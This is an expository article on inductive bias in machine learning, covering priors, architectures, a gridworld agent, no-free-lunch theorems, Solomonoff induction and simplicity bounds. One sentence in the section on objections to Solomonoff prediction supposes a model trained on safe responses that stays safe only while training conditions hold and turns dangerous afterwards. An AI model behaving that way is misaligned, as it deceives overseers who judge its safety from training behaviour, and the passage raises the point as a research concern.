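# Matching a learner's inductive bias to the structure of its task

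## What an inductive bias is and what it means for one to fit

In machine learning, an inductive bias is everything other than the training data that makes a learner prefer one answer to another on cases it has not seen. Every program that learns from examples has one, whether or not its designers intended it. It may be a rule that the answer must be a straight line, a penalty on complicated answers or, for a program that learns to act, a limit on how far ahead it plans. Researchers have long held that the kind and strength of the bias should fit the task and the amount of experience available.

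### Three measurements and two curves

Suppose y is measured as 1 at x = 0, 3 at x = 1 and 5 at x = 2, and we want to predict y at x = 3. The line y = 2x + 1 passes through all three points and gives 7. The curve y = 2x + 1 + x(x − 1)(x − 2) also passes through them, because the extra term is zero at 0, 1 and 2, but it gives 13. Multiplying the extra term by any number c keeps the fit perfect and changes the prediction to 7 + 6c, which can be any number. Most people would answer 7, and their reason for preferring it to 13 comes from outside the three measurements.

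Baxter (2011), in *A Model of Inductive Bias Learning*, sets out the usual formal parts of such a problem. A task consists of a probability distribution over pairs of an input and its correct output, and a loss, a number that is larger the more wrong an answer is. A learner takes a sample of these pairs, the training data, and returns a hypothesis, a function from inputs to outputs. Its hypothesis class is the set of functions it can return. Training error is the average loss on the training data, and test error is the expected loss on new pairs from the same distribution. As Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026) use the terms in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, a learner overfits when its test error is much higher than its training error, and underfits when its training error is high. A learner limited to horizontal lines underfits the three measurements, because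 its best choice, y = 3, misses two of them by 2. A learner that can use every polynomial fits them perfectly but could be wrong by any amount at x = 3.

A bias can exploit the task's structure, meaning regularities of the true answer such as simplicity, symmetry or locality. If y grows in a straight line, a bias toward straight lines helps the learner as much as many extra measurements would.

### Restriction and preference

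A convenient way to write down a bias is as a prior, the probability a learner gives each hypothesis before it sees data. Bayes' rule gives the posterior, the learner's probability for each hypothesis after it sees the data, by multiplying each prior by the probability of the data under that hypothesis and rescaling the results to sum to one. Suppose a learner starts with odds of 1,000 to 1 for the line over the curve that predicts 13. The three measurements fit both equally well, so the odds don't change, and the answer 7 comes entirely from the prior. Now suppose that measurements are noisy, and that each new one is ten times as probable under the curve as under the line. The odds are even after three new measurements and 100 to 1 for the curve after five.

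That learner has a preference, meaning it ranks hypotheses but lets enough data override the ranking. A restriction rules hypotheses out. If the learner had ruled out the curve, the same arithmetic would start it at probability zero, and no data could raise it because zero times anything is zero. *Decision Tree Learning*, a set of course notes on Tom Mitchell's 1997 machine-learning textbook, gives a classic program as an example of each. ID3, which builds trees of questions, prefers short trees but allows long ones, while candidate elimination considers only hypotheses its description language can express.

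The notes rate preferences as generally the better choice, and Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, argues that learners do not need restrictions. Wilson's running example is a high-degree polynomial with a penalty on each coefficient that grows with the power of x. If the penalty is the squared coefficient, multiplied by ten once for each power of x, the line 2x + 1 has a total penalty of 41 and the curve, which multiplies out to x³ − 3x² + 4x + 1, has a total penalty of 2,061. Both fit the data perfectly, so the learner chooses the line, but it could still choose the curve if later data required it. Wilson fitted three simulated problems with a second-degree polynomial, an unpenalised fifteenth-degree one and a penalised fifteenth-degree one. The penalised polynomial did as well as or better than the other two at every size of training set.

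The preference must still match the task. Ebtekar and colleagues point out that a preference over an unlimited class protects against underfitting, but protects against overfitting only if it suits the problem. In Wilson's example, an equal penalty on every coefficient makes a high-degree polynomial a poor model of the same kind of data. With little data, a steep preference also acts much like a restriction. With a preference of 1,000 to 1, two contrary measurements do not change the learner's answer.

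Preferences, or soft constraints, appear to shape learning in large neural networks more than the hard limits on what the networks can represent do. *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026), a reply to critics in a debate about language models and linguistics, makes this point.

### Strength and direction

A bias's strength is how far it narrows the learner's choice of hypotheses, and its direction is which hypotheses it favours. *Evaluation and Selection of Biases in Machine Learning* (Gordon and desJardins, 1995) illustrates the difference with a learner that must work out which blocks are stable on a table from their size, colour and shape. The learner sees a small blue cube, which is stable, and a small red sphere, which rolls off. If its bias favours size and colour, it may conclude that small blue blocks are stable. If it may use only shape, it concludes that cubes are stable.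 Both conclusions fit the two examples, but they disagree about a small blue sphere, and only the learner that uses shape correctly predicts that it will roll off.

With two values for each feature, there are eight kinds of block and 2⁸ = 256 ways to sort them into stable and unstable. Of these, 64 agree with the two examples, and exactly half of the 64 make the small blue sphere stable. A learner with no bias can therefore only guess, and the no-free-lunch theorem extends this result to learning in general. A learner that may use only colour has four hypotheses, and so does a learner that may use only shape. Their biases are equally strong, and the two examples leave each learner with a single hypothesis. One of these two hypotheses is false, but the training error can't show which because both fit the examples.

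A bias can therefore fail in three ways. It is too weak if it leaves too many hypotheses open, as when the learner allows all 256 sortings and has only two examples. It is too strong if it excludes or heavily penalises the true answer, as when the learner may only declare all blocks stable or none. It is of the wrong kind if it favours a structure that the task lacks, as the bias toward colour does. The last two overlap, since the learner that uses only colour cannot express the truth either, but they need different repairs. A bias that is too strong needs loosening, but a learner with the wrong kind of bias would not benefit from more freedom in the same direction, such as a wider range of colours.

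### Where a bias sits

According to *The FIL Hypothesis* (2026), designers can bring in prior knowledge through the training data, the hypothesis set, the learning algorithm and the final choice of a hypothesis. Although the definition of inductive bias leaves out the data itself, a decision about what to add to the data can be a bias. For example, adding a rotated copy of a photograph under the same label assumes that rotation does not change what the picture shows.

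The most familiar source of inductive bias in a neural network is its architecture. *Teasing Apart Architecture and Initial Weights as Sources of Inductive Bias* (Bencomo, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) compares four common designs. A multilayer perceptron connects every unit in one layer to every unit in the next and builds in almost no assumptions about its input. A convolutional network slides the same small filters across an image, which builds in the assumptions that nearby pixels are related and that a pattern can appear anywhere. An LSTM processes a sequence in order and carries forward a fixed-size memory, while a transformer has direct access to all positions at once.

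They also showed that a network's starting weights can carry their own bias. On a task of learning concepts from five labelled pictures, with random starting weights, the perceptron reached 63.5% accuracy and the other three designs about 72%. The researchers then used many related tasks to find starting weights from which one training step was enough. With these weights, all four designs reached between 82% and 86%. However, every design failed badly on tasks very different from those used in the search.

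Inductive bias also depends on the optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the weights during training. Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This*, trained a small network on three scrambled versions of a handwritten-digit task, one after another. The network forgot less of the earlier versions when trained with an optimiser called Shampoo than with two common alternatives, and from the same starting weights it reached a more compact internal representation. In practice, then, the hypothesis class is the set of functions that training can reach, which may be smaller than the set the architecture can express.

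Regularisation, an added penalty in the training objective, is equivalent to a prior. Weight decay penalises the sum of the squared weights, and *Softly Induced Functional Simplicity* (2026) describes it as in effect a Gaussian prior. Such a prior gives a weight w a probability proportional to exp(−w²/2τ²), where τ is the width of the bell curve. The negative logarithm of prior times likelihood is then the ordinary training loss plus w²/2τ² for each weight. A smaller τ gives a heavier penalty and a stronger bias.

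### An agent in a small grid

A learner that acts has further places for a bias. *Gridworld*, an interactive page that reproduces an example from Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook on reinforcement learning, is small enough to work through by hand. The agent, which is the learner and decision-maker, moves on a grid of five by five cells. The grid and its rules are the environment, and the cell where the agent stands is the state. The agent has four actions, a step north, south, east or west. After each action the environment returns a reward, a number the agent tries to accumulate:

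- An ordinary step earns 0. A step off the edge earns −1 and leaves the agent in place.
- Any action in cell A, in the top row and second column, earns 10 and moves the agent to the bottom of that column.
- Any action in cell B, in the top row and fourth column, earns 5 and moves the agent two cells down.

A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions from what it observes. The agent looks for the policy with the highest return, the sum of future rewards with a reward k steps later multiplied by γᵏ. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets the planning horizon, or how far ahead the agent counts rewards.

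An agent that keeps walking up to A earns 10 every five moves, an average of 2 per move. One that keeps walking up to B earns 5 every three moves, an average of about 1.67. For an agent that starts two cells below B with γ = 0.9, the loop through A has a discounted return of 16.0 and the loop through B 14.9, so the agent crosses over to A. With γ = 0.5, the returns are 0.6 and 1.4, so it keeps returning to B. If the designer cares about long-run reward, γ = 0.5 is a bias toward nearby rewards that lowers the average reward per move by a sixth in this grid.

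The reward can also carry an inductive bias. *On Inductive Biases in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Hessel, van Hasselt and colleagues, 2019) examines the common practice of clipping every reward to the range from −1 to 1 when training agents on Atari video games. Clipping makes learning more stable across games whose scores differ widely in size. In the grid, it would make A and B worth the same, so the agent would prefer the shorter loop through B.

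What an agent observes determines its hypothesis class, the set of policies it can choose from. An agent that sees its exact cell has 4²⁵ fixed policies, about a quadrillion. An agent that sees only its column has 4⁵ = 1,024. With γ = 0.9, this restriction doesn't reduce the return the agent can achieve, because one of the 1,024 policies is optimal from every cell. That policy goes east in the first column, north in the second and west in the rest. An agent that sees only its row also has 1,024 policies, but none of them reaches A from every cell, since the agent would have to go east along the top row from one side of A and west from the other. Memory can make up for the missing observation. Starting below the top row, an agent that counts its moves can go west four times to reach the first column, then east once and north from there. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) treats this as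 the general case, in which an agent updates an internal state with each observation and its policy chooses actions based on that state.

### The principle and its origin

For a given task and amount of data, test error is lowest when the bias favours hypotheses that share the structure of the true answer and leaves little room for others. Under a weaker bias, more hypotheses fit the data by accident, so the learner more often picks a wrong one (estimation error, in learning theory). Strengthening the bias eventually excludes or heavily penalises the true answer (approximation error), and no amount of data can correct an exclusion. A learner with more examples can do well with a weaker bias. For an agent, the hypotheses are policies and the examples are experience in the environment.

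Hessel and colleagues tested agents with different discount factors in a corridor of nine cells. Each step left gave the agent a reward of −1, each step right gave a small positive reward, and reaching the right-hand end gave a bonus of 9. After 5,000 steps of experience, agents with a discount factor between 0.5 and 0.9 earned the most reward per step, and agents with lower or higher values earned less.

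Baxter notes that the best possible bias is a hypothesis class containing only the right answer, but finding that class means solving the original problem. Advice to match the bias to the task is therefore useful only when someone knows something general about the task before solving it. In Baxter's example of handwriting recognition, removing small shifts and rotations from an image helps with every character, so a designer can build in that step without knowing how to recognise any of them.

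The argument that learning needs a bias goes back to *The Need for Biases in Learning Generalizations*, a 1980 technical report by Tom Mitchell, then at Rutgers University. Mitchell used the word "bias" for anything, apart from agreement with the training examples, that leads a program to pick one general rule instead of another, and argued that agreement with the examples never settles the choice by itself. The count of blocks above is a small example. His list of useful biases included factual knowledge of the domain, the intended use of what the program learns, and simplicity. *AI Biases as Asymmetries* (2025) cautions that Mitchell's argument shows only that a biased learner can beat an unbiased one, not that more bias is better than less or that every bias is better than none.

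The next step was to let a program change its own bias. *Acquisition of Appropriate Bias for Inductive Concept Learning* (Utgoff and Mitchell, 1982) distinguished a strong bias, which leaves few hypotheses to consider, from an appropriate one, which leads to correct inferences. In its example, a program learns when a certain method solves an integral. The method works for odd powers of the cosine, but the program's language had terms for particular integers and for integers in general and none for odd integers. Once the program had seen the fifth and seventh powers as positive examples and an even power as a negative one, no description in its language fitted. Provided the labels were right, this proved the bias wrong. The remedy was to derive the missing term from the steps of a worked solution and add it to the language. A failure to fit cannot reveal a bias that is too weak, because a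 language that is too rich always contains some description that fits. Utgoff (1986) developed the approach further in *Shift of Bias for Inductive Concept Learning*.

*Quantifying the inductive bias in concept learning* (Haussler, 1986) measures the strength of a bias by the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension of the hypothesis class, which is the largest number of cases that the class can label in every possible way. An interval on a line can pick out either, both or neither of two points, but it cannot pick out the outer two of three points and skip the middle one, so intervals have dimension 2. A lower dimension means a stronger bias, and Haussler related it to the number of examples that a learner needs. For concepts such as "red, and between 5 and 12 in size", the guarantee for a simple algorithm with no preference for short descriptions requires a number of examples proportional to the number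 of attributes, relevant or not. A learner that takes the shortest description consistent with the data needs a number of examples that grows only with the logarithm of the attribute count. Finding the shortest description is computationally intractable in general, so Haussler proposed a fast approximation that needs slightly more examples.

These guarantees hold for any distribution of examples, but they assume that the true concept has the form the learner is looking for. The dimension measures only the strength of a bias. The learner that looks at colour and the learner that looks at shape have classes of the same dimension, so a designer cannot use Haussler's number to choose between them.

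## Why no single bias suits every task

In the example with eight kinds of block, a learner with no bias could only guess about the small blue sphere. The no-free-lunch theorems extend that result to every learner that works from data alone. Any such learner fails on some tasks that a learner with a different bias would solve. Ebtekar and colleagues give a short proof by counting.

### The counting argument

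Suppose there are n possible inputs and k possible outputs. A function assigns one output to each input, so there are kⁿ functions. If a learner has seen the correct output for m of the inputs, a function that fits the data can still take any of the k values at each of the other n − m inputs, so kⁿ⁻ᵐ functions fit. If we then fix the output at one unseen input, kⁿ⁻ᵐ⁻¹ of these functions remain, whichever output we choose. The data therefore give no reason to prefer one output over another at that input. In the blocks example, n = 8, k = 2 and m = 2.

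Ebtekar and colleagues use an example in which the inputs and outputs are the whole numbers from 0 to 18. A learner observes that 4 maps to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11, and must predict what 0 maps to. About 288 quintillion (19¹⁶) functions fit these observations. For each of the 19 possible answers, about 15 quintillion (19¹⁵) of these functions give that answer.

Most people would guess f(x) = x, which sends 0 to 0. The cubic f(x) = x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11) fits the observations equally well, because the product is zero at 4, 8 and 11. Arithmetic here is modulo 19, which means keeping only the remainder after division by 19, so the cubic sends 0 to −352, which is 9 modulo 19.

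The standard advice to choose a small hypothesis class can narrow the predictions to one, but a class's size doesn't determine which prediction that is. There are 19⁴ = 130,321 polynomials of degree three or less. Of these, 19 fit the three observations, and each gives a different value at 0. The class of lines has only 19² = 361 members, and just one fits, f(x) = x, which predicts 0 at 0. But the rival cubic also belongs to a class of 361, the functions of the form x³ − 4x² + ax + b. It is the only member of that class that fits the observations, and it predicts 9 at 0.

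The two classes are equally small and reach zero training error, but each suits only one of the two true functions. If the true function is f(x) = x, the best function in the cubic class is wrong on 16 of the 19 inputs, and so is the best line if the true function is the cubic, because a cubic equation modulo 19 has at most three solutions.

The cubic class looks tailored to the data, since Ebtekar and colleagues built it from a function that already fitted them. They concede this and ask why the class of lines looks any less tailored, except that we already preferred lines. Preferring low-degree functions isn't a safe rule either. The function that sends 0–9 to 0 and 10–18 to 10 is easy to describe, but the best line gets 9 of the 19 inputs wrong.

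Held-out examples do not break the symmetry. A learner could randomly draw functions that fit its training data, check each against the held-out examples and keep one that passes. That function is correct on the held-out inputs, but its outputs on other unseen inputs are still random.

### Learning the bias from earlier tasks

Even if a line has solved a hundred tasks in a row, that alone does not make a line more likely to solve the next one. Ebtekar and colleagues show this by applying the same counting argument to lists of tasks. In the example, a task is one of 19¹⁹ functions. If each function has a number, the list of tasks that a learner will meet is itself a function, from a task's position in the list to the number of its function. Past tasks are observations of that larger function, and each of the 19¹⁹ possibilities for the next task appears in equally many of the lists that agree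 with the past.

Their toy model of evolution makes the same point. Each creature in an infinite population is born with a fixed function from the integers 0–18 to the integers 0–18. Every day the creatures are given a number, and those whose function returns that same number survive. The numbers on the first three days are 4, 8 and 11. If every function was equally common at the start, only one in 19 of the remaining creatures survives a fourth day with a new number, the same as chance. Selection here is equivalent to Bayes' rule, with the starting population as the prior. The survivors do better than chance only if functions like f(x) = x were more common at the start.

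Experience with related tasks can still help a great deal. Bencomo and colleagues used many tasks to find starting weights that raised accuracy on new tasks of the same kind. But we have to assume that the next task will be of the same kind, because we can't prove it from the earlier ones.

### What the theorem rules out

The best-known no-free-lunch theorem, published by David Wolpert in 1996, shows that all learners have the same error on unseen inputs when it is averaged over all possible tasks with equal weight on each. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning*, give the example of someone who predicts each morning for three days whether the oatmeal will be tasty, knowing only how it was on the days before. There are eight possible histories and 2⁷ = 128 prediction rules. Every rule makes no errors on one history, one error on three, two errors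 on three and three errors on one, so all 128 rules have an average error rate of one half.

Wolpert concluded that all learning algorithms perform equally well on average when all tasks are weighted equally. On that view, cross-validation, which picks the candidate that does best on held-out data, is no better justified than picking the one that does worst. Sterkenburg and Grünwald reject the conclusion because it depends on the equal weighting. Equal weighting assumes that every answer for an unseen case is equally likely whatever the learner has seen, which makes learning impossible. They add that Wolpert needs to justify this assumption, and that critics can reject it without first proving that the world is orderly.

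*What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020) later expressed a learner's performance as an inner product of two vectors, both indexed by all the possible target functions. One vector contains the learner's error on each target, and the other contains the probability of each target. A learner does well when its errors fall on improbable targets, which is what it means for its bias to match the task. When all targets are equally probable, no match is possible.

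Even without any assumption about how tasks are weighted, every learner that uses only data does badly on some task where another learner does well. In a textbook version that Sterkenburg and Grünwald cite, a learner that sees at most half of the possible inputs has an expected error of at least a quarter on some yes-or-no task, while another learner makes no errors on that task.

In a sense, many standard methods escape even this, because they need a second input besides the data. Empirical risk minimisation, for example, returns the function with the lowest training error from a hypothesis class that someone must supply. Sterkenburg and Grünwald argue that we should judge such a method relative to that class. For a class of size |F| and n random examples, the method's expected error exceeds that of the best function in the class by at most √(ln|F| / 2n). For a class of 361 functions and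 1,000 examples, that is about five percentage points. A method that returns the function with the highest training error has a matching guarantee that its expected error will be close to that of the worst function in the class, so the two methods are not equally good.

The five points apply equally to the lines and the cubics in the 19-number example. A learner with the cubic class will reliably come close to the best cubic, even when the best cubic is wrong on 16 of the 19 inputs. General theory can therefore justify the method, but choosing the class requires knowledge of the particular problem. Sterkenburg and Grünwald accept that this knowledge rests on further assumptions, which lead back to the philosophical problem of induction.

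### Are real tasks like random ones?

Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2024), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, argued that the theorems don't bear directly on practice, because real tasks are far from a uniform draw. They used Kolmogorov complexity as their measure, which is the length of the shortest program, in a fixed programming language, that outputs a given string. A very short program can output a million zeros, but a million coin flips almost certainly need a program about as long as the sequence itself.

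Counting shows that structure is rare among strings. There are fewer than 2ⁿ⁻ᵏ⁺¹ programs of at most n − k bits, so at most a fraction 2¹⁻ᵏ of n-bit strings can be compressed by k bits or more. For example, at most one string in 1,024 can be compressed by 11 bits or more. No program can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general, but any compressor gives an upper bound on it.

Goldblum and colleagues compressed a large collection of Amazon reviews to 393 megabytes, compared with 837 after shuffling the same data. A set of speech recordings compressed to 8.4 gigabytes, compared with 9.7 after shuffling. If every dataset of that size were equally likely, the chance of such compression would be extremely small. The researchers also used trained neural networks to compress the labels of image and table datasets, which is closer to what a learner needs. Most of the labels shrank to well below the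 size of a direct encoding.

They then asked whether neural networks favour simple answers. In one test, they packed rows of tables, on subjects such as airline delays and advertising clicks, into the pixels of small images and trained convolutional networks on them. Neighbouring pixels had no special relation, so the networks' bias toward local patterns didn't suit the data, but they still predicted well. An upper bound on their error, calculated from their training error, their compressed size and the number of examples, was close to their actual error on new data. That supports a general bias toward simplicity, although only a comparison with models built for tables could show how much the mismatch reduced accuracy.

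To test language models, the researchers generated number sequences from small arithmetic formulas, such as (2 + i) × i, which gives 0, 3, 8, 15. The probability GPT-3 assigned to a sequence fell exponentially with the length of the shortest formula for it, and larger versions of GPT-3 favoured simple sequences more. Training on human text might explain this, so the researchers also tested versions of GPT-2 with random weights. Each model generated 100,000 sequences of 100 binary symbols, and the researchers measured a sequence's complexity as the length of the shortest block that produces it by repetition.

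| Source of the sequences | Mean complexity |
|---|---|
| Uniform random | 98.36 |
| GPT-2, untrained (three sizes) | 97.99 to 98.00 |
| GPT-2 Base, trained | 60.81 |
| GPT-2 Medium, trained | 48.41 |
| GPT-2 Large, trained | 46.34 |

With so many samples, the difference between untrained models and chance is statistically clear, but it is small, about a third of a symbol in 98. Nearly all of the simplicity in this test came from training.

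Their most practical claim was that one learner can serve both small and large datasets. GoogLeNet, a small convolutional network, reached 93.8% accuracy on the small image dataset CIFAR-10 and 69.8% on the much larger ImageNet. ViT-B/16, a big transformer, reached 72.0% and 81.1% on the same datasets. A blend of the two, with a penalty on using the transformer, reached 93.9% and 81.1%. But on CIFAR-100 the blend scored 72.0%, below GoogLeNet's 75.2%. The researchers chose which two networks to blend and which one to favour, so the blend still depends on some of the human judgement it was meant to replace.

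Goldblum and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can mathematically prove facts about the distribution of real-world datasets. Ebtekar and colleagues do not dispute the findings, but they ask in which language the data are simple, and why a learner should expect the next task to be simple too. The count of task lists above is an objection to arguing from past success.

### Solomonoff induction

The classical attempt at a bias for every task is Solomonoff induction, which Ray Solomonoff proposed in the 1960s. It predicts the next bit of a sequence by considering every program that could have produced the sequence so far, with more weight on shorter programs. In the notation of *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction* (2025), the prior probability of a string x is

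M(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p)),

where the sum runs over programs p whose output begins with x, and ℓ(p) is the length of p in bits. The probability that the next bit is 1 is M(x1)/M(x), where x1 is x with a 1 added. Roughly speaking, M(x) is the chance of getting x by feeding coin flips to a computer as its program.

Suppose the sequence so far is ten zeros. A program that prints zeros forever might take 20 bits, and one that prints ten zeros and then ones might take 35 (both lengths are invented). The first gets 2¹⁵ = 32,768 times the weight of the second, so the learner predicts another zero with near certainty. If a one appears, the learner discards the first program and relies on the second. The bias therefore favors shorter programs without ruling out any computable pattern.

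The guarantee uses log loss, which is −log₂ of the probability a predictor gave to what happened. A forecast of one half has a loss of one bit, and a correct forecast made with certainty has a loss of zero. Let ν be any predictor in the mixture, with weight w. Then M(x) is at least w·ν(x), and taking logarithms shows that M's total loss exceeds ν's by at most log₂(1/w). This excess is M's regret against ν, and its upper limit is roughly the length of ν's program. If that program is 1,000 bits long, M's total loss exceeds ν's by at most about 1,000 bits, however long the sequence runs.

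This does not contradict the no-free-lunch theorems, because the guarantee covers M's accuracy only relative to its rivals. On a sequence of coin flips, Solomonoff induction does no better than guessing, and neither does any rival without advance knowledge of the flips.

### Favouring what is already at hand

The bound is weak against a rival that draws on a lot of background knowledge. A program that contains a trained language model may be billions of bits long, and a regret limit that large is too loose to be useful on a task with a thousand examples. Ebtekar and colleagues propose measuring a program's length given the information the learner already has, which they call its information vantage point. Formally, they give the universal computer an oracle, a store of data q that any program can read. If q holds a snapshot of the web, a short program can fetch a language model from it, so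 that model no longer counts as complicated.

One illustration is the task of producing the text of *Hamlet*. Someone starting with nothing must write out the whole play, someone with decompression software needs only the compressed file, and someone online needs only a short download command. The bias therefore favours accessible programs, and which programs are accessible depends on what the learner knows.

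Their regret theorem bounds how far a rival with code p can get ahead of the universal predictor that has q. The rival's lead on data x is at most MI(p : x), plus a constant that depends only on the choice of computer. MI(p : x) is the number of bits by which the universal predictor's loss on x would fall if someone added p to its store. The proof is short:

1. With p in its store, the universal predictor can run the rival, so it loses at most a constant more than the rival does.
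2. Adding q to the store as well costs at most another constant.
3. The rival's lead over the predictor that has only q is therefore no more than what adding p would save, plus a constant.

A rival that beats q by 1,000 bits must therefore contain about 1,000 bits of information about the data that q lacks. By a second theorem, a procedure that uses only q, random numbers and r bits of new code produces, on average, a rival with at most about r bits of such information. An engineer therefore cannot build a predictor that does much better than q unless they have relevant information that the learner lacks, or write a long program that happens to suit the data.

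In the 19-number example, a short program can select f(x) = x after one observation. No short program would select the rival cubic before all three observations were available, because describing that cubic requires writing 4, 8 and 11 into the code. This difference breaks the tie between the two classes of 361, but only for a learner that judges simplicity much as we do.

The theorem covers only log loss. If we count mistakes instead, an adversary can work out each forecast and supply the opposite bit, so the universal predictor is always wrong. Either "always 0" or "always 1" would be right at least half the time on the same sequence, and both are very short programs. Ebtekar and colleagues think such a sequence is unlikely to arise naturally, because constructing it requires an incomputable calculation, but they leave a general bound to future work.

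### Objections

How simple a hypothesis is depends on the language used to describe it. Neth (2022) points out in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* that a universal computer can have any operations built in. On a "gruesome" one, ten zeros followed by ones has a shorter program than zeros forever, so after ten zeros the learner expects a one. The term refers to the philosopher Nelson Goodman's invented colour "grue", which describes things already observed if they are green and all other things if they are blue. Every green emerald seen so far supports "all emeralds are grue" as well as it supports "all emeralds are green". Ebtekar and colleagues apply this to AI safety, noting that training a model only on safe responses fits "safe while some condition of training holds, and dangerous once it stops" as well as it fits "always safe".

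The usual defence is that any universal computer can imitate any other with a translator program, so two measures of complexity differ by at most the translator's length. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, replies that this helps only if we fix the two computers and let the sequence grow. For a given sequence, we can make the difference as large as we like by choosing a suitable pair of computers. If the translator takes 2,000 bits and the data 100, the translator's length is too loose a limit to constrain the prediction.

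Ebtekar and colleagues accept that almost any preference can be presented as a simplicity bias, and they put all the languages a learner has into the oracle. A gruesome language is then merely hard to reach for a learner that doesn't already have one. This is a good reply as far as it goes, but their theorem holds for every q, so a learner whose oracle contained gruesome languages would have the same guarantee against the rivals accessible to it, and would still expect a one after ten zeros.

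Solomonoff's ideal predictor is also incomputable, and an argument from the philosopher Hilary Putnam shows that no computable predictor could have the same guarantee. For any computable predictor, a program can generate a sequence by computing the predictor's forecast at each step and choosing a next bit to which it assigns a probability of at most one half. The predictor loses at least one bit per step, while the program predicts the sequence perfectly, so the predictor's regret grows without limit. A computer can approximate Solomonoff's predictions ever more closely, but Sterkenburg notes that no computable rule for when to stop and act on the approximation preserves the guarantee.

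Neth turns these two problems into a dilemma. Defenders answer the language problem by proving that the predictions of different universal computers converge as data accumulate, and incomputability by pointing to computable approximations. But the approximations do not always converge with each other, so defenders must either give up their answer to the language problem or keep a method that nobody can run.

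Sterkenburg also doubts that simplicity explains the guarantee. The guarantee holds because the mixture gives every computable hypothesis some weight, and any other set of positive weights would give a bound of the same form. And every method that a computer can run counts as an approximation of Solomonoff induction relative to some universal computer, so the advice to approximate Solomonoff induction rules out none of them.

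This bears on claims that neural networks succeed because they resemble Solomonoff induction. The 2025 paper quoted above treats language models as computable approximations to Solomonoff induction, and Ebtekar and colleagues see preliminary evidence for a rough resemblance. One of the main findings is that randomly initialised networks favour functions that a common compression algorithm can shorten. Sterkenburg considers this interesting and possibly significant, but says that it identifies one particular bias and that researchers still have to find out which kinds of data that bias suits.

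## How error changes with the strength of a simplicity bias

A simplicity bias is a preference for functions with short descriptions or few abrupt changes. Learning theory predicts how error changes with the strength of this bias, and researchers have tested the prediction on neural networks small enough to study in full.

### Two sources of error

Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David (2014), in *Understanding Machine Learning*, split a learner's error into two parts. Write L(h) for the test error of a hypothesis h, H for the hypothesis class and h_S for the hypothesis the learner returns after seeing the training data S. Adding and subtracting the error of the best hypothesis in the class gives

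L(h_S) = min L(h) + [L(h_S) − min L(h)],

where both minima run over H. The first term is the approximation error, which more examples can't reduce, and the term in brackets is the estimation error.

The functions on the whole numbers 0 to 18 show both approximation error and estimation error. Suppose the true function is the rival cubic and every input is equally likely. The best line is wrong on 16 of the 19 inputs, an approximation error of 84%. The class of all polynomials of degree three or less contains this cubic, so its approximation error is zero. But 361 of those polynomials fit any two examples, and one picked at random from them has an expected estimation error of about 85%. Both classes therefore do badly with two examples. Four examples determine the cubic, so the larger class then makes no errors, while every line still has an error of at least 84%. If the true function is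 a line, two examples are enough to identify it within the class of lines, but the larger class still has an expected error of about 85% after two examples.

Shalev-Shwartz's lecture slides, *Introduction to Machine Learning*, call the choice between the two errors the bias-complexity trade-off.

### A guarantee for a finite class

If the class is finite and contains the true function, we can bound the error with a short argument. The learner returns any function that fits all m training examples, which are independent draws from the distribution it will face later.

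1. Call a function bad if its test error is more than ε. A random example exposes a bad function with probability greater than ε, so a bad function fits all m examples with probability less than (1 − ε)ᵐ, which is at most e^(−εm).
2. The class has at most |H| bad functions, so the chance that any of them fits all the examples is at most |H|e^(−εm).
3. Set this chance equal to a small number δ and solve for ε.

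With probability at least 1 − δ, the learner's error is therefore at most

(ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / m.

For a class of 361 functions, 1,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the limit on error is 0.9%. The earlier guarantee for the same class allowed an error about five percentage points above the best function's, because it did not assume that the class contained the true function.

Now let H be the set of functions that some fixed language can describe in at most K bits. There are fewer than 2^(K+1) such descriptions, so ln|H| is less than (K + 1) ln 2, or about 0.69 for each bit. With δ = 0.05, the limits are:

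| Longest description allowed (K) | 100 examples | 1,000 examples |
|---|---|---|
| 10 bits | 0.11 | 0.011 |
| 20 bits | 0.18 | 0.018 |
| 40 bits | 0.31 | 0.031 |
| 60 bits | 0.45 | 0.045 |
| 80 bits | 0.59 | 0.059 |

Suppose the shortest description of the true function takes 20 bits. With 100 examples, a learner that allows descriptions of up to 20 bits has an error bound of 0.18. Allowing 60 bits raises the bound to 0.45, close to the 0.5 error of random guessing on a yes-or-no question. Each extra bit doubles the size of the class and adds 0.7 percentage points to the bound. Below 20 bits, the class no longer contains the true function, so the guarantee no longer holds, and with enough examples the learner finds that nothing in its class fits. The best K is therefore the smallest one for which the class contains the true function.

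The limit covers the worst function that fits the examples, so a learner that chooses well among the functions that fit can do much better. If a 10-bit function agrees with the true function on nearly every input, a cap of 10 bits may give lower error than a higher cap when examples are scarce or noisy.

### From a cap to a preference

Designers rarely know K in advance, but they can use a prior instead of the cap. Each function f then gets a share δP(f) of the allowed failure probability δ, where P(f) is its prior probability, rather than an equal share. The shares still add up to at most δ, so the argument above limits the error of a function f that fits the data to (ln(1/P(f)) + ln(1/δ))/m. In the *Supplementary Information* to a 2025 paper described below, Mingard, Rees and colleagues trace this form of the bound to the computer scientist David McAllester.

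Any yes-or-no function of seven yes-or-no inputs can be described in 128 bits, one for each combination of inputs. A prior can split its probability equally among the 129 description lengths from 0 to 128 bits, and then equally among the functions of each length. A 20-bit function then gets a probability of at least 2⁻²⁰/129, and the upper bound on error after 100 examples is 0.22. This prior rules out no functions, yet its bound is only four percentage points worse than the 0.18 for a learner that knew the right cap on description length.

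This prior gives each level of complexity the same total probability, so a learner that draws a function from it is as likely to get a 20-bit function as a 100-bit one. But there are about 2⁸⁰ times as many 100-bit functions, so any particular one is about 2⁸⁰ times less likely than a particular 20-bit function.

### Networks with an adjustable bias

Many researchers had suggested that neural networks have a simplicity bias, but it was hard to show that this bias, rather than some other property, made them predict well. To test this, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, needed a way to weaken the bias without changing the rest of the network.

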